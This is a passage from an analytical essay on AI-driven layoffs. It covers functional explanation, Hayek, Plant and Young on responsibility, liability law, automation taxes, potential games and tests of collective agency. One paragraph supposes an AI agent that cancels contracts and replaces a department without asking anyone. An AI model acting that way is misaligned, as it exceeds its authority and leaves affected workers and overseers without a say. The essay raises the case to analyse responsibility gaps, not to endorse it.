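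Reddy is probably right that the word "purpose" can apply where nobody had a goal. The heart has a purpose, or at least a function, in this sense, and Alexander accepts this use of the word for undesigned systems with no people in them. He also agrees that the processes he named after Moloch are worth discussing, but he would not say they have a purpose. Two countries in an arms race, for example, do not form a system whose purpose is to have an arms race.

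Reddy's account gives two conflicting answers about the layoffs. The fall in spending results from how the market rewards firms, and a tax could prevent it, so it looks like a purpose by the standard he applies to the Civil Service. But he also defines a system's purpose as the implicit justification for its continued existence, meaning the problems it solves. By that definition the fall in spending is not a purpose, because it solves no problem for the firms, their staff or their customers.

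### When an effect counts as a function

Reddy's definition is close to Wright's analysis of function, in which an effect of a practice is its function if it helps explain why the practice persists. The philosopher G. A. Cohen used a similar idea to defend Marx in *Karl Marx's Theory of History* (1978). Cohen argued that a society's economic arrangements last because they help it develop its productive power, just as birds have hollow bones because hollow bones make it easier to fly. He thought people could have good evidence for such an explanation without knowing the mechanism, as naturalists did when they saw that animals' traits suited their lives before Darwin explained why.

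Jon Elster, another philosopher with an interest in Marx, thought this much too permissive. A practice and its supposed benefit may appear together because something else causes both, and nobody can rule that out without identifying a mechanism. Elster required a feedback loop, in which the practice benefits some group and the benefit leads that group to keep the practice going. He also required that the people involved neither intend the effect nor understand where it comes from, since otherwise their intentions would explain what they do. He found very few examples in social science that met all his conditions. The survival of profitable firms was one of the few candidates he took seriously.

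The example of the twenty firms illustrates the condition. The table gives one firm's yearly profit, in millions of dollars, compared with its profit if no firm switches.

| Number of firms that have switched | A firm that has switched | A firm that has kept its staff |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | +6.5 | −3.5 |
| 10 | +3.0 | −7.0 |
| 15 | −0.5 | −10.5 |
| 19 | −3.3 | −13.3 |

In every row, a firm that has switched is $10 million better off than one that has not, entirely because its costs are lower. With that money it can expand, or survive a bad year that would ruin a competitor, and other firms may copy it. Switching therefore spreads because it saves money, so cost-cutting meets the condition. We hardly need the theory for most real firms, because their managers switch to save money and will say so. The theory is more useful for managers like those in Alchian's survey, who are not trying to adjust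 their workforce at all.

Lost spending does not meet the condition. Each switch costs every firm $0.7 million, including the nineteen that had nothing to do with it, so the loss gives the firm that caused it no advantage over the others. If a central bank restored all the lost spending, firms that had switched would be $10 million ahead of where they started and the others would be back where they started, so switching would still spread. If switching saved nothing but still reduced spending, the two columns would be identical and the firms that switched would have no advantage.

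A complication arises if losses of more than $10 million a year bankrupt a firm, because the last five firms to keep their staff then fail as a result of the fall in spending. The fall helps to explain why only automated firms are left, so on a loose reading of Wright it would count as a function. The philosopher Elliott Sober answered puzzles of this kind well with the example of a toy in which balls of several sizes drop through smaller and smaller holes. Only the smallest balls reach the bottom, and all of those happen to be green, but they get through because they are small. Among the twenty firms, falling sales make survival harder, as the narrowing holes do in the toy, while a firm's costs determine whether it survives.

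Marx thought that unemployed workers were useful to employers because they held down everyone else's wages, so a Marxist might propose this as a different purpose for the layoffs. But lower wages benefit all employers, including those who laid nobody off, so they give no firm a special reason to switch to AI. They also make it cheaper to keep staff, so the supposed benefit of layoffs gives firms less reason to make them. Employers might still lobby together for policies that keep unemployment high, but that would be an ordinary intention, and the evidence for it would be in what they say and pay for.

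### Is the invisible hand an agent?

Something can behave like an agent even if nobody can say what it is for. Gunnar Zarncke, who has designed large automated systems, asks whether the invisible hand might be an agent in this sense. Markets do not think, so he proposes four criteria that an observer can check from outside:

- It persists over time and adapts when its surroundings change.
- Past events affect its later behaviour in ways that no single participant accounts for.
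- Different interventions produce different, organised responses, and not just general decline.
- It recovers after a disruption.

Markets meet these standards fairly well. If a government caps the price of bread, the price stops rising but queues form, quality falls and some customers pay bribes. If a currency collapses, people go on trading in goods or foreign money. Contracts, stocks of goods and balance sheets carry the effects of past trades forward, and Zarncke treats them as a kind of memory. He uses the market to test theories of agency, without concluding that it is an agent. He considers a theory too narrow if it cannot handle the case of the market, and too loose if it counts the market as an agent too quickly.

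One reader replied that the market's behaviour is just one way of adding up what individuals do, and is somewhat predictable because people are similar. This is true of the price cap, since a shopper who cannot offer the baker more money can queue earlier instead. But the reply is incomplete, because a person's behaviour is also the combined behaviour of cells. List argues that what matters is whether treating the whole as an agent explains its behaviour clearly better. Showing that would take a more exact test than Zarncke's.

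His criteria are easy to meet. A river persists for thousands of years and adjusts to the weather. Old floods shaped the bed that directs its water today. It responds to a dam by forming a lake, to dredging by flowing faster, and to a landslide by changing course. Few people would call a river an agent, and Pettit would not call a bond market one either.

The criteria are more useful for finding out which results of competition come back when someone tries to stop them. If a government banned layoffs, firms could still cut their wage bills by not replacing people who leave. If it taxed automation at home, some would send the work abroad. In both cases, firms would still be under pressure to lower costs and would find another way to do it. But if a central bank restored the $280 million of lost spending, no firm would have a reason to reduce it again.

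## The view that responsibility does not depend on intent

One might argue that nobody can owe anything for a fall in spending that was nobody's goal. Friedrich Hayek defended a similar conclusion in *The Mirage of Social Justice* (1976). He argued that only conduct can be just or unjust, and that nobody's conduct determines how much each person ends up with in a market. In a passage reproduced in *Hayek on Social Justice*, he admits that many market outcomes would look very unjust if somebody had chosen them. But he says that when markets first arose, nobody intended or foresaw their effects on particular people, and that societies kept markets because they improve the prospects of "all or most". He concludes that demanding justice from such a process is "clearly absurd".

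The British political philosopher Raymond Plant replied that injustice can lie in how people respond to an outcome as well as in how it arose. Nobody causes an earthquake, but a government treats the survivors unjustly if it could dig them out and chooses not to. Plant also argued that people can be responsible for market outcomes that they foresee and could avoid, even if they do not intend them. Lawmakers who have read Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas cannot predict which bookkeeper will lose her job to AI, but they can predict the general pattern and, if the model is right, prevent it. Hayek's own definition is compatible with this reply, because he accepted that a state of affairs can be unjust if someone is responsible for letting it come about.

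### Hayekian answers

*The Mantle of Justice* restates Hayek's main argument that a market has no coherent set of goals, so justice applies only to the conduct of the people and firms in it. This does not answer Plant, because when a legislature rejects a tax, that is also conduct and can be unjust.

A better answer is that markets are full of harm that people could foresee and avoid. In 1410, two Gloucester schoolmasters sued a rival whose new school had forced them to cut their fees. The court gave them nothing, and few people today would call their loss unjust. Plant therefore has to say which harms count as unjust, and he put most weight on basic needs. *Raymond Plant, F. A. Hayek and social justice* calls his case for a strict duty to meet them very powerful, but concludes that it supports a safety net and not necessarily a general rule of distribution by need. Hayek accepted a minimum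 income outside the market, so he and Plant disagree less about policy than about what justice means. A safety net would help the twenty firms' former staff who cannot pay their rent, but every firm would still have a reason to switch.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hayek also thought that the rules of a market could be just or unjust, but that the resulting incomes could not. This view does not count against an automation tax, because the tax is a general rule that applies to every firm. *Is Social Justice a Mirage?* (2019) adds that a thorough critique of social justice must deal with rules that predictably favour some groups over others. The layoffs might also fail Hayek's own test of improving the prospects of all or most people. If all twenty firms switch to AI, the firms and their former staff are worse off, while the AI supplier and customers who keep their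 jobs gain. Hayek's best remaining objection is that no government knows enough to set the tax correctly.

### Young's social connection model

The American philosopher Iris Marion Young thought that the ordinary idea of responsibility, which she called the liability model, fits some harms poorly. Holding people liable normally requires showing that they caused the harm voluntarily and had no good excuse. In *Responsibility and Global Justice* (2005), Young discusses clothing factories where employees, some aged 13 or 14, work 10 to 16 hours a day. The retailer J. C. Penney bought clothes through an American importer, which dealt with a Philippine exporter, which hired a contractor, which divided the work among smaller factories and people sewing at home. A factory manager who has workers beaten is plainly liable. But an owner who pays too little can say that competitors would undercut anyone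 who paid more, and shoppers can say that they have never met the workers.

Young calls this a structural injustice. Many people and institutions pursue their own goals within accepted rules, and together they put large groups at risk of domination or deprivation while others gain power or wealth. Under her social connection model, everyone whose actions contribute to the process shares a responsibility to change it.

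This responsibility differs from liability in five ways. Finding one person guilty does not clear the others. Normal business conditions may themselves be at fault, whereas liability treats harm as a departure from them. The aim is mainly to change the future, not to punish past wrongs. The responsibility is shared, because nobody can isolate each person's part in the outcome. People can fulfil it only by acting together. Young includes the victims among those who share it, as they have the strongest interest in change and know the conditions best.

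Laid-off workers fit Young's definition if they lose their livelihoods while the owners of AI companies grow rich, but a firm that loses $4 million a year does not. The twenty firms also differ from her factories because each firm's contribution is known to be $14 million. In a real economy, hardly anyone could trace a shop's lost sale to a particular layoff, so Young's model is more useful there.

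### Who should do what

Most people take part in more harmful processes than they can work to change, so Young suggested four grounds for deciding what each participant should do. A review of her posthumous book *Responsibility for Justice* lists them as power over the problem, privilege (which makes it easier to change one's habits), interest in change, and the collective ability to bring it about. The table applies them to the layoffs.

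| | Power | Privilege | Interest in change | Collective ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **AI developer** | Sets prices and terms of use | High, as it profits from every switch | Low | High, if there are few large developers |
| **Adopting firm** | Controls a twentieth of the layoffs | Moderate | High, if the others must change too | Trade associations |
| **Investor** | High for large funds, low for small savers | High for large funds | Depends on what else it owns | High for large funds |
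| **Customer** | Very low alone | Benefits from lower prices | High if their own job is at risk | Unions and consumer groups |
| **Legislature** | Can bind every firm | Members do not risk layoffs | Depends on voters | Very high |

The legislature can do the most, because it can change the payoffs for every firm at once. An adopting firm could support a tax on all twenty firms without losing much, but an agreement among the firms to automate less might break antitrust law. A developer could publish figures on how much its customers use AI to replace staff. Individual consumers can do little, and Young wrote that one shopper's refusal to buy would not change conditions in the factories.

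Whether investors gain from a firm's switch depends on what they own. Someone with 1 percent of only that firm gains $93,000 a year. Someone with 1 percent of all twenty firms gains $100,000 from the saving but loses $140,000 from lower sales, so they have a financial reason to oppose the switch. That reason could disappear if they also owned part of the AI supplier, which receives $10 million.

The four grounds can conflict. A developer has power and privilege but little interest in change, while a laid-off worker has a strong interest and little power. Young gave no formula for weighing the grounds, so we can use them to suggest what each participant might do but not to calculate each one's percentage of the responsibility.

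### Does this let wrongdoers off?

Young reserved liability for people who commit specific wrongs, such as a manager who has workers beaten. Barry and Ferracioli, in *Young on Responsibility and Structural Injustice*, ask what happens to people who should have helped to change an unjust process and did nothing. If Young stops holding their inaction against them after twenty years, they had little incentive to act. If she continues to hold it against them, her view is close to the liability model again. They also think it unfair if a country wastes its money, cannot help as a result, and leaves more careful countries to pay.

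Barry and Ferracioli also argue that people can still be liable for a harm when many others contribute to it. If Alice and Helen each light a fire big enough to burn down Tony's house, and the fires merge and destroy it, both are liable, even though the house would have burned down if only one of them had lit a fire.

The objection is good, but a view can meet it by assigning responsibility for the past as well as the future. *Structural injustice in contemporary political theory* (2024) attributes a view of this kind to Andrea Sangiovanni. Maeve McKeown takes a similar approach in a chapter of *What Is Structural Injustice?* (Browne and McKeown, 2024). She calls a structural injustice "pure" if nobody could foresee or remedy it, "avoidable" if powerful agents could remedy it but fail to, and "deliberate" if they keep it going because they benefit from it. She holds powerful agents morally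 responsible for avoidable and deliberate injustices.

McKeown uses clothing corporations as an example of deliberate injustice because they profit from their workers' weak position. Landlords profit from the high rents that contribute to homelessness but not from homelessness itself, so she classes housing deprivation as avoidable. AI suppliers resemble the landlords because they earn money from the layoffs but not from the fall in spending.

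It is harder to show that the fall in spending can be avoided. McKeown can cite a legal-aid programme in the South Bronx that prevented eviction in 86 percent of cases, but the evidence that an automation tax would keep up spending comes from a model. Fornaro and Wolf's model suggests that a central bank might do this better. A legislature that hesitates between these remedies is less to blame than one that ignores a remedy known to work.

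Young had a practical reason for avoiding blame. She thought people who feel accused become defensive and accuse someone else. Barry and Ferracioli reply that campaigners got shoppers to care about factory conditions partly by blaming companies such as Nike. Smyth (2021) also argues, in *Structural Injustice and the Emotions*, that Young's model is less realistic and effective than she hoped. Nobody has tested either approach on AI layoffs. The effect of blame may depend on the audience, since a chief executive may respond badly to an accusation that brings voters to a meeting.

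### How the law manages without intent

Courts regularly make people pay for harm they did not intend. People are liable for negligence if they took less care than a reasonable person would have. Under strict liability, even careful people must pay, as makers of defective products often do. American discrimination law also recognises disparate impact, where a neutral-looking practice falls more heavily on one group. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the Supreme Court ruled against a company that required a high-school diploma or test scores for better jobs. The requirements excluded far more Black workers than white ones and had no proven connection to the work, so the company's intentions did not matter. In April 2025 President Trump told federal agencies to give such cases low priority, but workers can still sue.

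None of these rules would normally make one of the twenty firms pay for its rivals' lost sales. Courts are reluctant to compensate purely financial losses in negligence cases, and they still treat most losses from competition as the Gloucester court did. Disparate impact law could apply to a firm's layoffs if they fell mainly on women, but not to their effect on other firms. These rules show that courts can assign liability without proof of intent, but a legislature would have to create a new rule to cover the fall in spending.

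Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, propose extending such rules to AI. They worry that companies could escape liability by using AI wherever the law requires a guilty state of mind. They argue that courts should therefore either presume that an AI program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of what it does, or hold the people who design and use it to an objective standard such as reasonable care. In their view, replacing a human agent with an AI one should not reduce the care a company owes.

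Proponents of this view argue that disregarding intent would not be unfair when an AI program causes harm. The law sometimes requires proof of a person's state of mind because people might otherwise be afraid to speak or act. In the United States, for example, public figures who sue for defamation must show that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the risk that it was. This reason does not apply to an AI program, because it has no liberty of its own to protect.

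Ayres and Balkin's examples are of things AI programs do, such as accusing a real person of invented crimes. The layoffs are different because the AI system may do its job perfectly, and the harm comes from the decision to use it. Ayres and Balkin also want regulation to cover that decision and to make companies bear the costs of the risks they impose on society. Applied to the twenty firms, this principle suggests a tax, though Ayres and Balkin do not discuss one.

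### When no person made the decision

Suppose a firm tells an AI agent to reduce costs, and the agent cancels contracts and replaces a department without asking anyone. No manager decided on those layoffs. Writers on AI call this a responsibility gap too.

Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, think existing law can deal with much of the problem. In their view, legal intent has always been a way to allocate responsibility rather than a description of someone's mental state. In *Lucy v. Zehmer* (1954), a man who had signed an agreement to sell his farm said he had been joking, but the court held him to it because his words and conduct had seemed serious. Judges could likewise treat an AI agent's conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose and attribute it to the people or company behind it. Gervais and Nay criticise Ayres and Balkin for starting from the claim that AI has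 no intentions, but the firm would be responsible for its agent under either approach.

This solution requires someone who can be held responsible for the agent. In a 2026 paper excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), Shruti Rajagopalan points out that the law has given legal personality to corporations, Hindu idols and rivers, but always with human officeholders whom a court could question, prosecute or replace. AI agents sometimes act with no identifiable human in that role. Rajagopalan therefore argues that making them legal persons would be neither necessary nor sufficient, and that the real difficulty is enforcement.

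*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes designing AI agents to obey human laws. This could prevent a good deal of harm, even when nobody can find an agent's owner. It would not stop the layoffs, because replacing staff to save money is usually legal. The firms' agents could all obey the law and have a human who answers for them, and spending would still fall by $280 million.

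### A tax needs no culprit

To set an automation tax, a government has to know how much each automated task costs other firms, but not why a firm automated. Each of the twenty firms would owe the same $13.3 million whether a greedy manager, a kind manager or an AI agent had decided to automate, and a firm that paid the tax would not be admitting fault.

In 1960, the economist Ronald Coase analyzed such problems without looking for a culprit. One of his examples was a confectioner whose machinery disturbed a doctor, but only after the doctor had built a consulting room next to it. Stopping the noise would harm the confectioner just as allowing it harmed the doctor, so Coase asked which arrangement would cost less overall. He also argued that if bargaining cost nothing, the two could reach an efficient arrangement themselves. Similarly, nineteen firms could pay the twentieth $10 million to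 keep its staff. Each would pay about $0.5 million and avoid losing $0.7 million. But each would prefer to let the others pay, and real economies have thousands of firms.

The economist Kaushik Basu uses the term "large number problem" for behaviour that is harmless in itself but harmful when many people do it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, efficiency alone can justify regulating such behaviour. A legislature could therefore tax automation without deciding whether Hayek or Plant was right about justice.

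The government would still need accurate figures to set the tax, and Hayek's doubts about what governments can know are serious here. Suppose that former staff find better jobs than expected, so each firm's layoffs reduce spending by $5 million instead of $14 million. If all twenty firms switched, each would be $5 million a year better off. The correct tax would be $4.75 million, and every firm would pay it and switch. A tax of $13.3 million would stop them all from switching, and each would miss out on the $5 million gain. A government unsure of the figures could start with a low tax and raise it if displaced workers' incomes did not recover.

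Other recent proposals also apply regardless of intent. Fornaro and Wolf's wage subsidy, funded by a tax on capital owners, does not depend on why any firm laid people off. In October 2025, Senator Bernie Sanders called for a "robot tax" on large companies, with the money going to workers. Like the automation tax, it would treat two firms that automated equally the same way, whatever their motives.

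### What is lost without blame

A tax deters only what the government can measure, and firms could avoid it by moving work abroad. Fear of public disgrace might discourage some of this. The government would also need ordinary penalties for firms that lied about how much they had automated, and it could not impose those without finding a culprit.

Putting a price on harm can even encourage it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a study by Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini in which day care centers began fining parents who collected their children late. More parents then came late, because they treated the fine as a price. Similarly, some employers keep staff out of loyalty, and if an automation tax were low, they could come to feel that paying it gave them the right to replace those staff. A tax high enough to make automation unprofitable would avoid this problem, at least for firms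 that care mainly about money.

Workers would also lose the acknowledgement of wrongdoing that an apology gives, because a firm that has paid its automation tax can say that it owes nobody an apology. That is appropriate if nobody did wrong. But if a firm promised its staff that the AI system would only assist them when it had already decided to replace them, they have a complaint about the lie that no tax on automation addresses.

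Displaced workers would also lack legal standing, the right to bring their own claim. In a negligence case, the injured person sues and receives the damages. With a tax, the government collects the money and decides how to use it, and a bookkeeper could not sue over a rate that was too low. A legislature could give displaced workers a fixed right to part of the revenue, which they could claim without proving that anyone had wronged them. Young would also expect them to organise, which they could do without a court's permission.

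Before a government can set a tax or share out the revenue, it needs to know how many jobs AI is replacing. In March 2025, New York State began asking on its mass-layoff notices whether automation was a cause. Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner introduced a bill in November 2025 that would require large companies to report AI-related job losses to the Department of Labor every quarter, along with hiring and jobs left unfilled because of AI. Counting unfilled jobs would help capture the effect on young people whom firms never hired.

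Neither measure requires knowing what a firm intended, but both rely on the firm to report what caused its layoffs. A company that wants to impress investors may credit AI with layoffs that it would have made anyway, and one that fears a tax may call them restructuring. The reports would also leave out what happens to workers after they lose their jobs. To estimate how much spending the layoffs remove, a government would have to combine the reports with tax or payroll records of what the same workers earned later.

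## Testing whether a market behaves as if it had a goal

A government can tax automation without identifying anyone who intended the harm, but it has to predict how firms will respond. One way to do this is to treat the whole market as a single decision-maker and work out its as-if objective, the quantity it behaves as though it were maximising, whether or not anyone holds it as a goal. The layoff model is simple enough that we can calculate this quantity exactly and then check whether it still predicts correctly when conditions change.

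### One score for twenty firms

In 1996 the game theorists Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley defined a potential game as one with a single function, called the potential, that works for every player. When one player alone changes its choice, the potential changes by exactly as much as that player's payoff. Players who each pursue their own gain therefore all raise the potential, and they stop when none of them can raise it further alone.

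The twenty firms that can either keep their staff or switch to AI are playing such a game. A firm gains $9.3 million by switching whatever the others do, so one potential is $9.3 million times the number of firms that have switched. It is highest, at $186 million, when all twenty have switched. But each switch saves $10 million and destroys $14 million in sales, so the firms' combined profit falls by $4 million each time, and by $80 million in total.

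The version of the model in which firms automate only some of their tasks also has a potential. The derivation is not Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's own, but it needs only their profit formula. Leaving aside what a firm would earn if nobody automated, its profit has two parts: the gain from its own automation, and the sales it loses because its rivals automate. A firm cannot change the part that depends on its rivals, so we can ignore that part and add up the rest for all the firms. The potential is

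L × Σ[(s − ℓ/N)αᵢ − (k/2)αᵢ²],

where L is the number of tasks at each firm, αᵢ is the share that firm i automates, and Σ means that we add up the results for all N firms. As before, s is the saving per task, ℓ is the loss of sales per task, and k measures how quickly integration costs rise. The change in the firms' combined profit is

L × Σ[(s − ℓ)αᵢ − (k/2)αᵢ²].

The two formulas are the same except that the potential contains ℓ/N where combined profit contains ℓ. The twenty firms therefore behave as if one person ran them all and counted only a twentieth of the lost sales. No firm has this objective, because each cares only about its own profit.

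In the worked example, increasing automation from 35 to 68 percent raises the potential from 0.178 to 0.233 per unit of labour, while profit falls from 0.061 to 0.006. But the formulas for potential and profit both subtract lost sales. If we treated the potential as the market's goal, that goal would be to save money with too little regard for lost sales, rather than to destroy sales.

The existence of a potential is also weak evidence that the market acts like an agent. A firm's best choice in this model doesn't depend on what its rivals do, so the potential just adds up twenty separate problems. Twenty strangers in different towns who each decide how much petrol to buy also maximise the sum of their separate satisfactions, but nobody would call the group an agent.

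### What an oligopoly maximises

Slade (1994), in *What Does an Oligopoly Maximize?*, asked a similar question about industries with a few large firms. A monopolist maximises profit. On the standard account, a competitive industry behaves as if someone were maximising social welfare, even though every firm is selfish. Slade derived the conditions under which an oligopoly also behaves as if one agent were maximising a "fictitious" objective. She found that an equilibrium is generally unstable if it isn't a maximum of this objective.

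The layoff model has only one equilibrium, which maximizes the potential. But adding firms moves the as-if objective away from welfare, contrary to the standard account of competition, because of the demand externality. The objective includes half of the lost sales when there are two firms, a twentieth when there are twenty, and almost none when there are thousands.

A similar gap appears in the oldest model of oligopoly, which Augustin Cournot published in 1838. In that model, firms choose how much to produce, and the price falls as total output rises. *A Gibbsian approach to potential game theory* gives one potential for firms that compete and another for firms that collude. The potential for collusion is the industry's total profit.

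Suppose two firms have no costs and sell at a price of 10 minus their total output. If they produce amounts q₁ and q₂, their combined profit is 10(q₁ + q₂) − q₁² − q₂² − 2q₁q₂. The potential, which is their as-if objective when they compete, is the same except that it contains q₁q₂ once instead of twice. That term is the money each firm loses because the other's output lowers the price, and combined profit counts it twice because both firms lose it. Competing firms produce 6.7 units between them, while a cartel would produce 5, so customers benefit from competition by getting more goods at a lower price. An as-if objective that leaves out part of the firms' losses can therefore be good or bad for everyone else.

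### Changing the conditions

We need to compare the as-if objective with other possible goals when conditions change, because an explanation that fits only what has already happened is of little use. The first row of this table gives the share of tasks that firms automate in the model. Each of the other rows gives the share that a single decision-maker would choose for all the firms if it had the goal named on the left.

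| | Original case | Tax of 0.3325 per task | Lost income fully replaced | Two firms instead of twenty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **What the firms do** | 68% | 35% | 70% | 52.5% |
| **Save money, counting a twentieth of lost sales** | 68% | 35% | 70% | 68% |
| **Save money, ignoring lost sales** | 70% | 37% | 70% | 70% |
| **Maximise combined profit after tax** | 35% | 2% | 70% | 35% |
| **Destroy as many sales as possible** | 100% | 100% | Any share | 100% |

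In the original case, firms stop at 68 percent automation when they could have gone on to 100, so the market doesn't behave as if its goal were to destroy sales. If displaced workers recover all their income (η = 1), automation no longer reduces sales, and no firm does anything to bring the harm back. The level of automation that firms choose is then also the best one for them as a group.

Full replacement of lost wages is a rather easy test, because no amount of automation could then reduce sales. Partial replacement is a harder one. Suppose workers recover 40 percent of their lost wages instead of 30. Each automated task then destroys 0.30 in sales instead of 0.35. To keep total lost sales unchanged, firms would have to raise automation to 80 percent. Instead they automate 68.5 percent, and lost sales fall from 0.239 to 0.206 per unit of labour. Automation rises slightly because it has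 become a little cheaper for the firm itself, not because firms are trying to make up for the reduced harm per task.

These results apply to the firms in the model, which make only one decision. A real firm that wanted to bankrupt its rivals might lobby against benefits for displaced workers, and the model would not include that lobbying.

The tax lowers the gain from each automated task by 0.3325, which moves the maximum of the as-if objective to 35 percent, the same level the firms choose. A tax half as large would move both to 52 percent. But the first two rows are guaranteed to agree, because the objective comes from the same formula as the firms' choices. To test a real market, a researcher would have to estimate the objective from behaviour at one tax rate and then check whether it predicted behaviour at another.

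That would not be easy with twenty firms. In the original case, counting a twentieth of lost sales instead of none changes the prediction by only two percentage points, a difference that ordinary errors in the data could easily hide.

Reducing the number of firms is harder to reconcile with the idea that the market has a goal. Suppose mergers turn the twenty firms into two, with the same tasks and the same customers. Each firm now bears half of the lost sales that its automation causes, so it automates only 52.5 percent of its tasks. The as-if objective that counted a twentieth of the losses still predicts 68 percent. To predict 52.5 percent, we have to replace it with one that counts half.

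If only ten of the firms merge, the merged firm automates 52.5 percent of its tasks and the other ten firms automate 68 percent of theirs. A single objective can reproduce this only if it weights a dollar of lost sales ten times as heavily when the merged firm causes the loss as when one of the other firms does.

A goal normally survives this kind of reorganisation. A company that merged its twenty departments into two might get better or worse at meeting its cost target, but we would expect it to keep the target. One could reply that the market's goal was always to save money while counting only one firm's share of the losses, and that the number of firms is another condition, like the tax. This fits every column of the table, but only by building the firms' separate incentives into the market's supposed goal.

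### When a group counts as an agent

Several researchers have tried to make List's explanatory test for agency precise for single systems. Laurent Orseau and colleagues (2018) infer a system's possible goals from its behaviour and estimate how likely it is to be an agent. Matt MacDermott and colleagues (2024) measure how well we can predict a system's behaviour by assuming it pursues a given goal.

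Zachary Kenton and colleagues (2023) define agents as systems that would act differently if their actions affected the world in a different way. One of the twenty firms meets this definition, because it would stop automating if automation stopped saving money.

*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) extends this work to groups. A utility function assigns each outcome a number according to how good it is, and a policy is a rule for choosing. In the simplest version of the paper's account, a decision-maker is an agent with a particular utility function if, in every situation possible in the model, it chooses a policy that gives the highest expected utility. The agent is non-trivial if its policy is not the same in every situation.

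One test of whether a group is an agent uses causal abstraction, which means finding a simple high-level model that correctly predicts what interventions do in a detailed low-level one. A researcher first decides which parts of the detailed model correspond to each part of the simple one, then changes something in the detailed model, makes the corresponding change in the simple model, and compares the results. If the results always match, the simple model is valid. If a valid simple model also has one rational decision-maker where the detailed model has several, those several form a collective agent.

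The main example is a common two-part design for AI systems that learn from rewards. One part, the critic, aims only to predict accurately how much reward each action will bring. The other part, the actor, chooses the action with the highest prediction, so neither part aims at the reward itself.

Suppose the system can press a button or do nothing. A light comes on 20 percent of the time if the system does nothing and 60 percent of the time if it presses the button. The system gets a reward 80 percent of the time when the light is on and 10 percent of the time when it is off. An accurate critic predicts a 24 percent chance of a reward for doing nothing and 52 percent for pressing, so the actor presses. If an experimenter swaps the two reward rates, the critic's predictions change to 66 percent for doing nothing and 38 percent for pressing, so the actor does nothing. However the experimenter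 changes the light or the rewards, the actor and critic together behave as a single agent that wanted rewards would.

This matters to people who want to know what an AI system has an incentive to influence. If they examine the actor and the critic separately with a standard method, neither seems to have an incentive to control the light, even though the whole system does. Kenton and colleagues had suggested treating the two parts as one agent, and Jørgensen and colleagues prove that this simplification is valid.

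### A shared goal is not enough

The members of a group can all want the same thing without the group being a collective agent. Jørgensen and colleagues give an example in which two agents each choose 0 or 1. Both receive 2 if they both choose 1, both receive 1 if they both choose 0, and neither receives anything if they choose differently. A single agent making both choices would always pick 1 for each. But if both agents are choosing 0, neither can gain by changing alone, so they may get stuck there, and a model that treats them as a single agent would then predict the wrong choice.

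The result depends on how the agents reason. If each assumes the other will adapt to its choice, both choose 1, and the pair does behave like one agent.

This game has a potential because both players receive the same payoff, which can serve as the potential. Having a potential is therefore not enough to make a group act like a single agent. The firms in the layoff model, by contrast, don't share a goal, and each would benefit if its rivals automated less, but they never get stuck below the maximum of their potential.

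### Countries that vote on pollution

Real groups may behave like an agent only approximately, so Jørgensen and colleagues also ran a simulation to measure how closely they do. It has five countries with 1,000 citizens in total, and each country votes on how much to pollute. Citizens benefit from some pollution at home but dislike total world pollution, some more than others.

The researchers then made pollution less attractive to some citizens, as a tax or a campaign might. They tried to predict each country's new pollution level by treating the country as a single agent with the same kind of preferences as a person. They trained a neural network on 1,000 such changes to infer a country's preferences from those of its citizens, then tested it on 500 new changes. They compared it with a baseline that always predicted the original pollution level.

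| Voting method | Average error, country as one agent | Average error, baseline | Reduction in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Vickrey–Clarke–Groves** | 0.062 | 1.254 | 95% |
| **Median vote** | 0.142 | 1.248 | 89% |
| **Random dictator** | 5.077 | 4.645 | −9% |

Under the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves method, citizens report their preferences and make or receive payments that remove any reason to lie. The country then chooses the level that is best for its citizens as a whole. Mathematically, such a country is exactly like a single agent, so the small remaining error comes from estimation. The single-agent model worked almost as well for the median vote, and this result is more informative because nobody had proved in advance that the model would work there.

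Under the random-dictator method, the country picks a citizen by lot and does what that citizen wants. Treating the country as an agent made the predictions 9 percent worse than the baseline. The country pursues one person's goals in each draw, but the next draw may select someone with different goals, and the network cannot predict who that will be. The country therefore has no goal that lasts from one draw to the next. The twenty firms also lacked a lasting goal when mergers changed their as-if objective, although their behaviour was perfectly predictable.

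The simulation tests whether each country is an agent, not whether all five together are one, but we can work that out in a simple case. If the world total harmed all five countries equally, they would have a potential that included the harm only once, although all five suffer it. The world would then act as if it counted only a fifth of the damage, just as the market of twenty firms acts as if it counted a twentieth of the lost sales.

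### Can we prove that the market is not an agent?

Jørgensen and colleagues also prove, in their Proposition 16, that a group is not a non-trivial agent if three conditions hold. The members must have fixed policies, meaning that no member would change its policy whatever happened in the rest of the model. The simple model must keep all the information on which the group's decision depends. Finally, every situation in the simple model must correspond to some intervention in the detailed one.

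The proof starts with any two situations in the simple model, each of which corresponds to an intervention in the detailed model. The members' policies never change, so they are the same after both interventions. The group's policy must therefore be the same too, and a group whose policy never changes is at most a trivial agent.

At first the proposition seems to cover the layoff model. Each firm automates 68 percent of its tasks whatever its rivals do, and the firms choose at the same time without observing anything, so the simple model loses no information. If we allow only interventions that change what firms choose, the firms' policies are fixed and the market is at most a trivial agent.

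But suppose we can also change the tax. The firms then move from 68 percent to 35, so their policies are not fixed and the proposition no longer applies. This alone would not make the market an agent. However, a single decision-maker who maximised the potential would respond to every tax rate exactly as the firms do. If we build the simple model around that decision-maker, the market passes the test and counts as a non-trivial collective agent. The firms are the same in both cases, and the result changes only because we allow a different list of interventions.

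The shorter list, which lets only rivals' choices change, is too short to test for goals. With that list, each firm also has a fixed policy, so the same reasoning would make the firm no more of an agent than the market. Goals show up in how something responds when the payoffs change, so a test that never changes the payoffs will miss them.

The longer list has the opposite problem. The twenty strangers buying petrol would all respond to a petrol tax, and describing them as one decision-maker would be just as accurate. It also helps to check whether the members depend on one another. The actor in the AI system could not track the reward without the critic's predictions, so the two together do something that neither would do alone. Each of the twenty firms would respond to the tax in the same way even if the other nineteen ignored it. We can call the market an agent under this definition, but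 that doesn't help us predict anything we couldn't predict from the firms' separate incentives.

### Goals that fit anything

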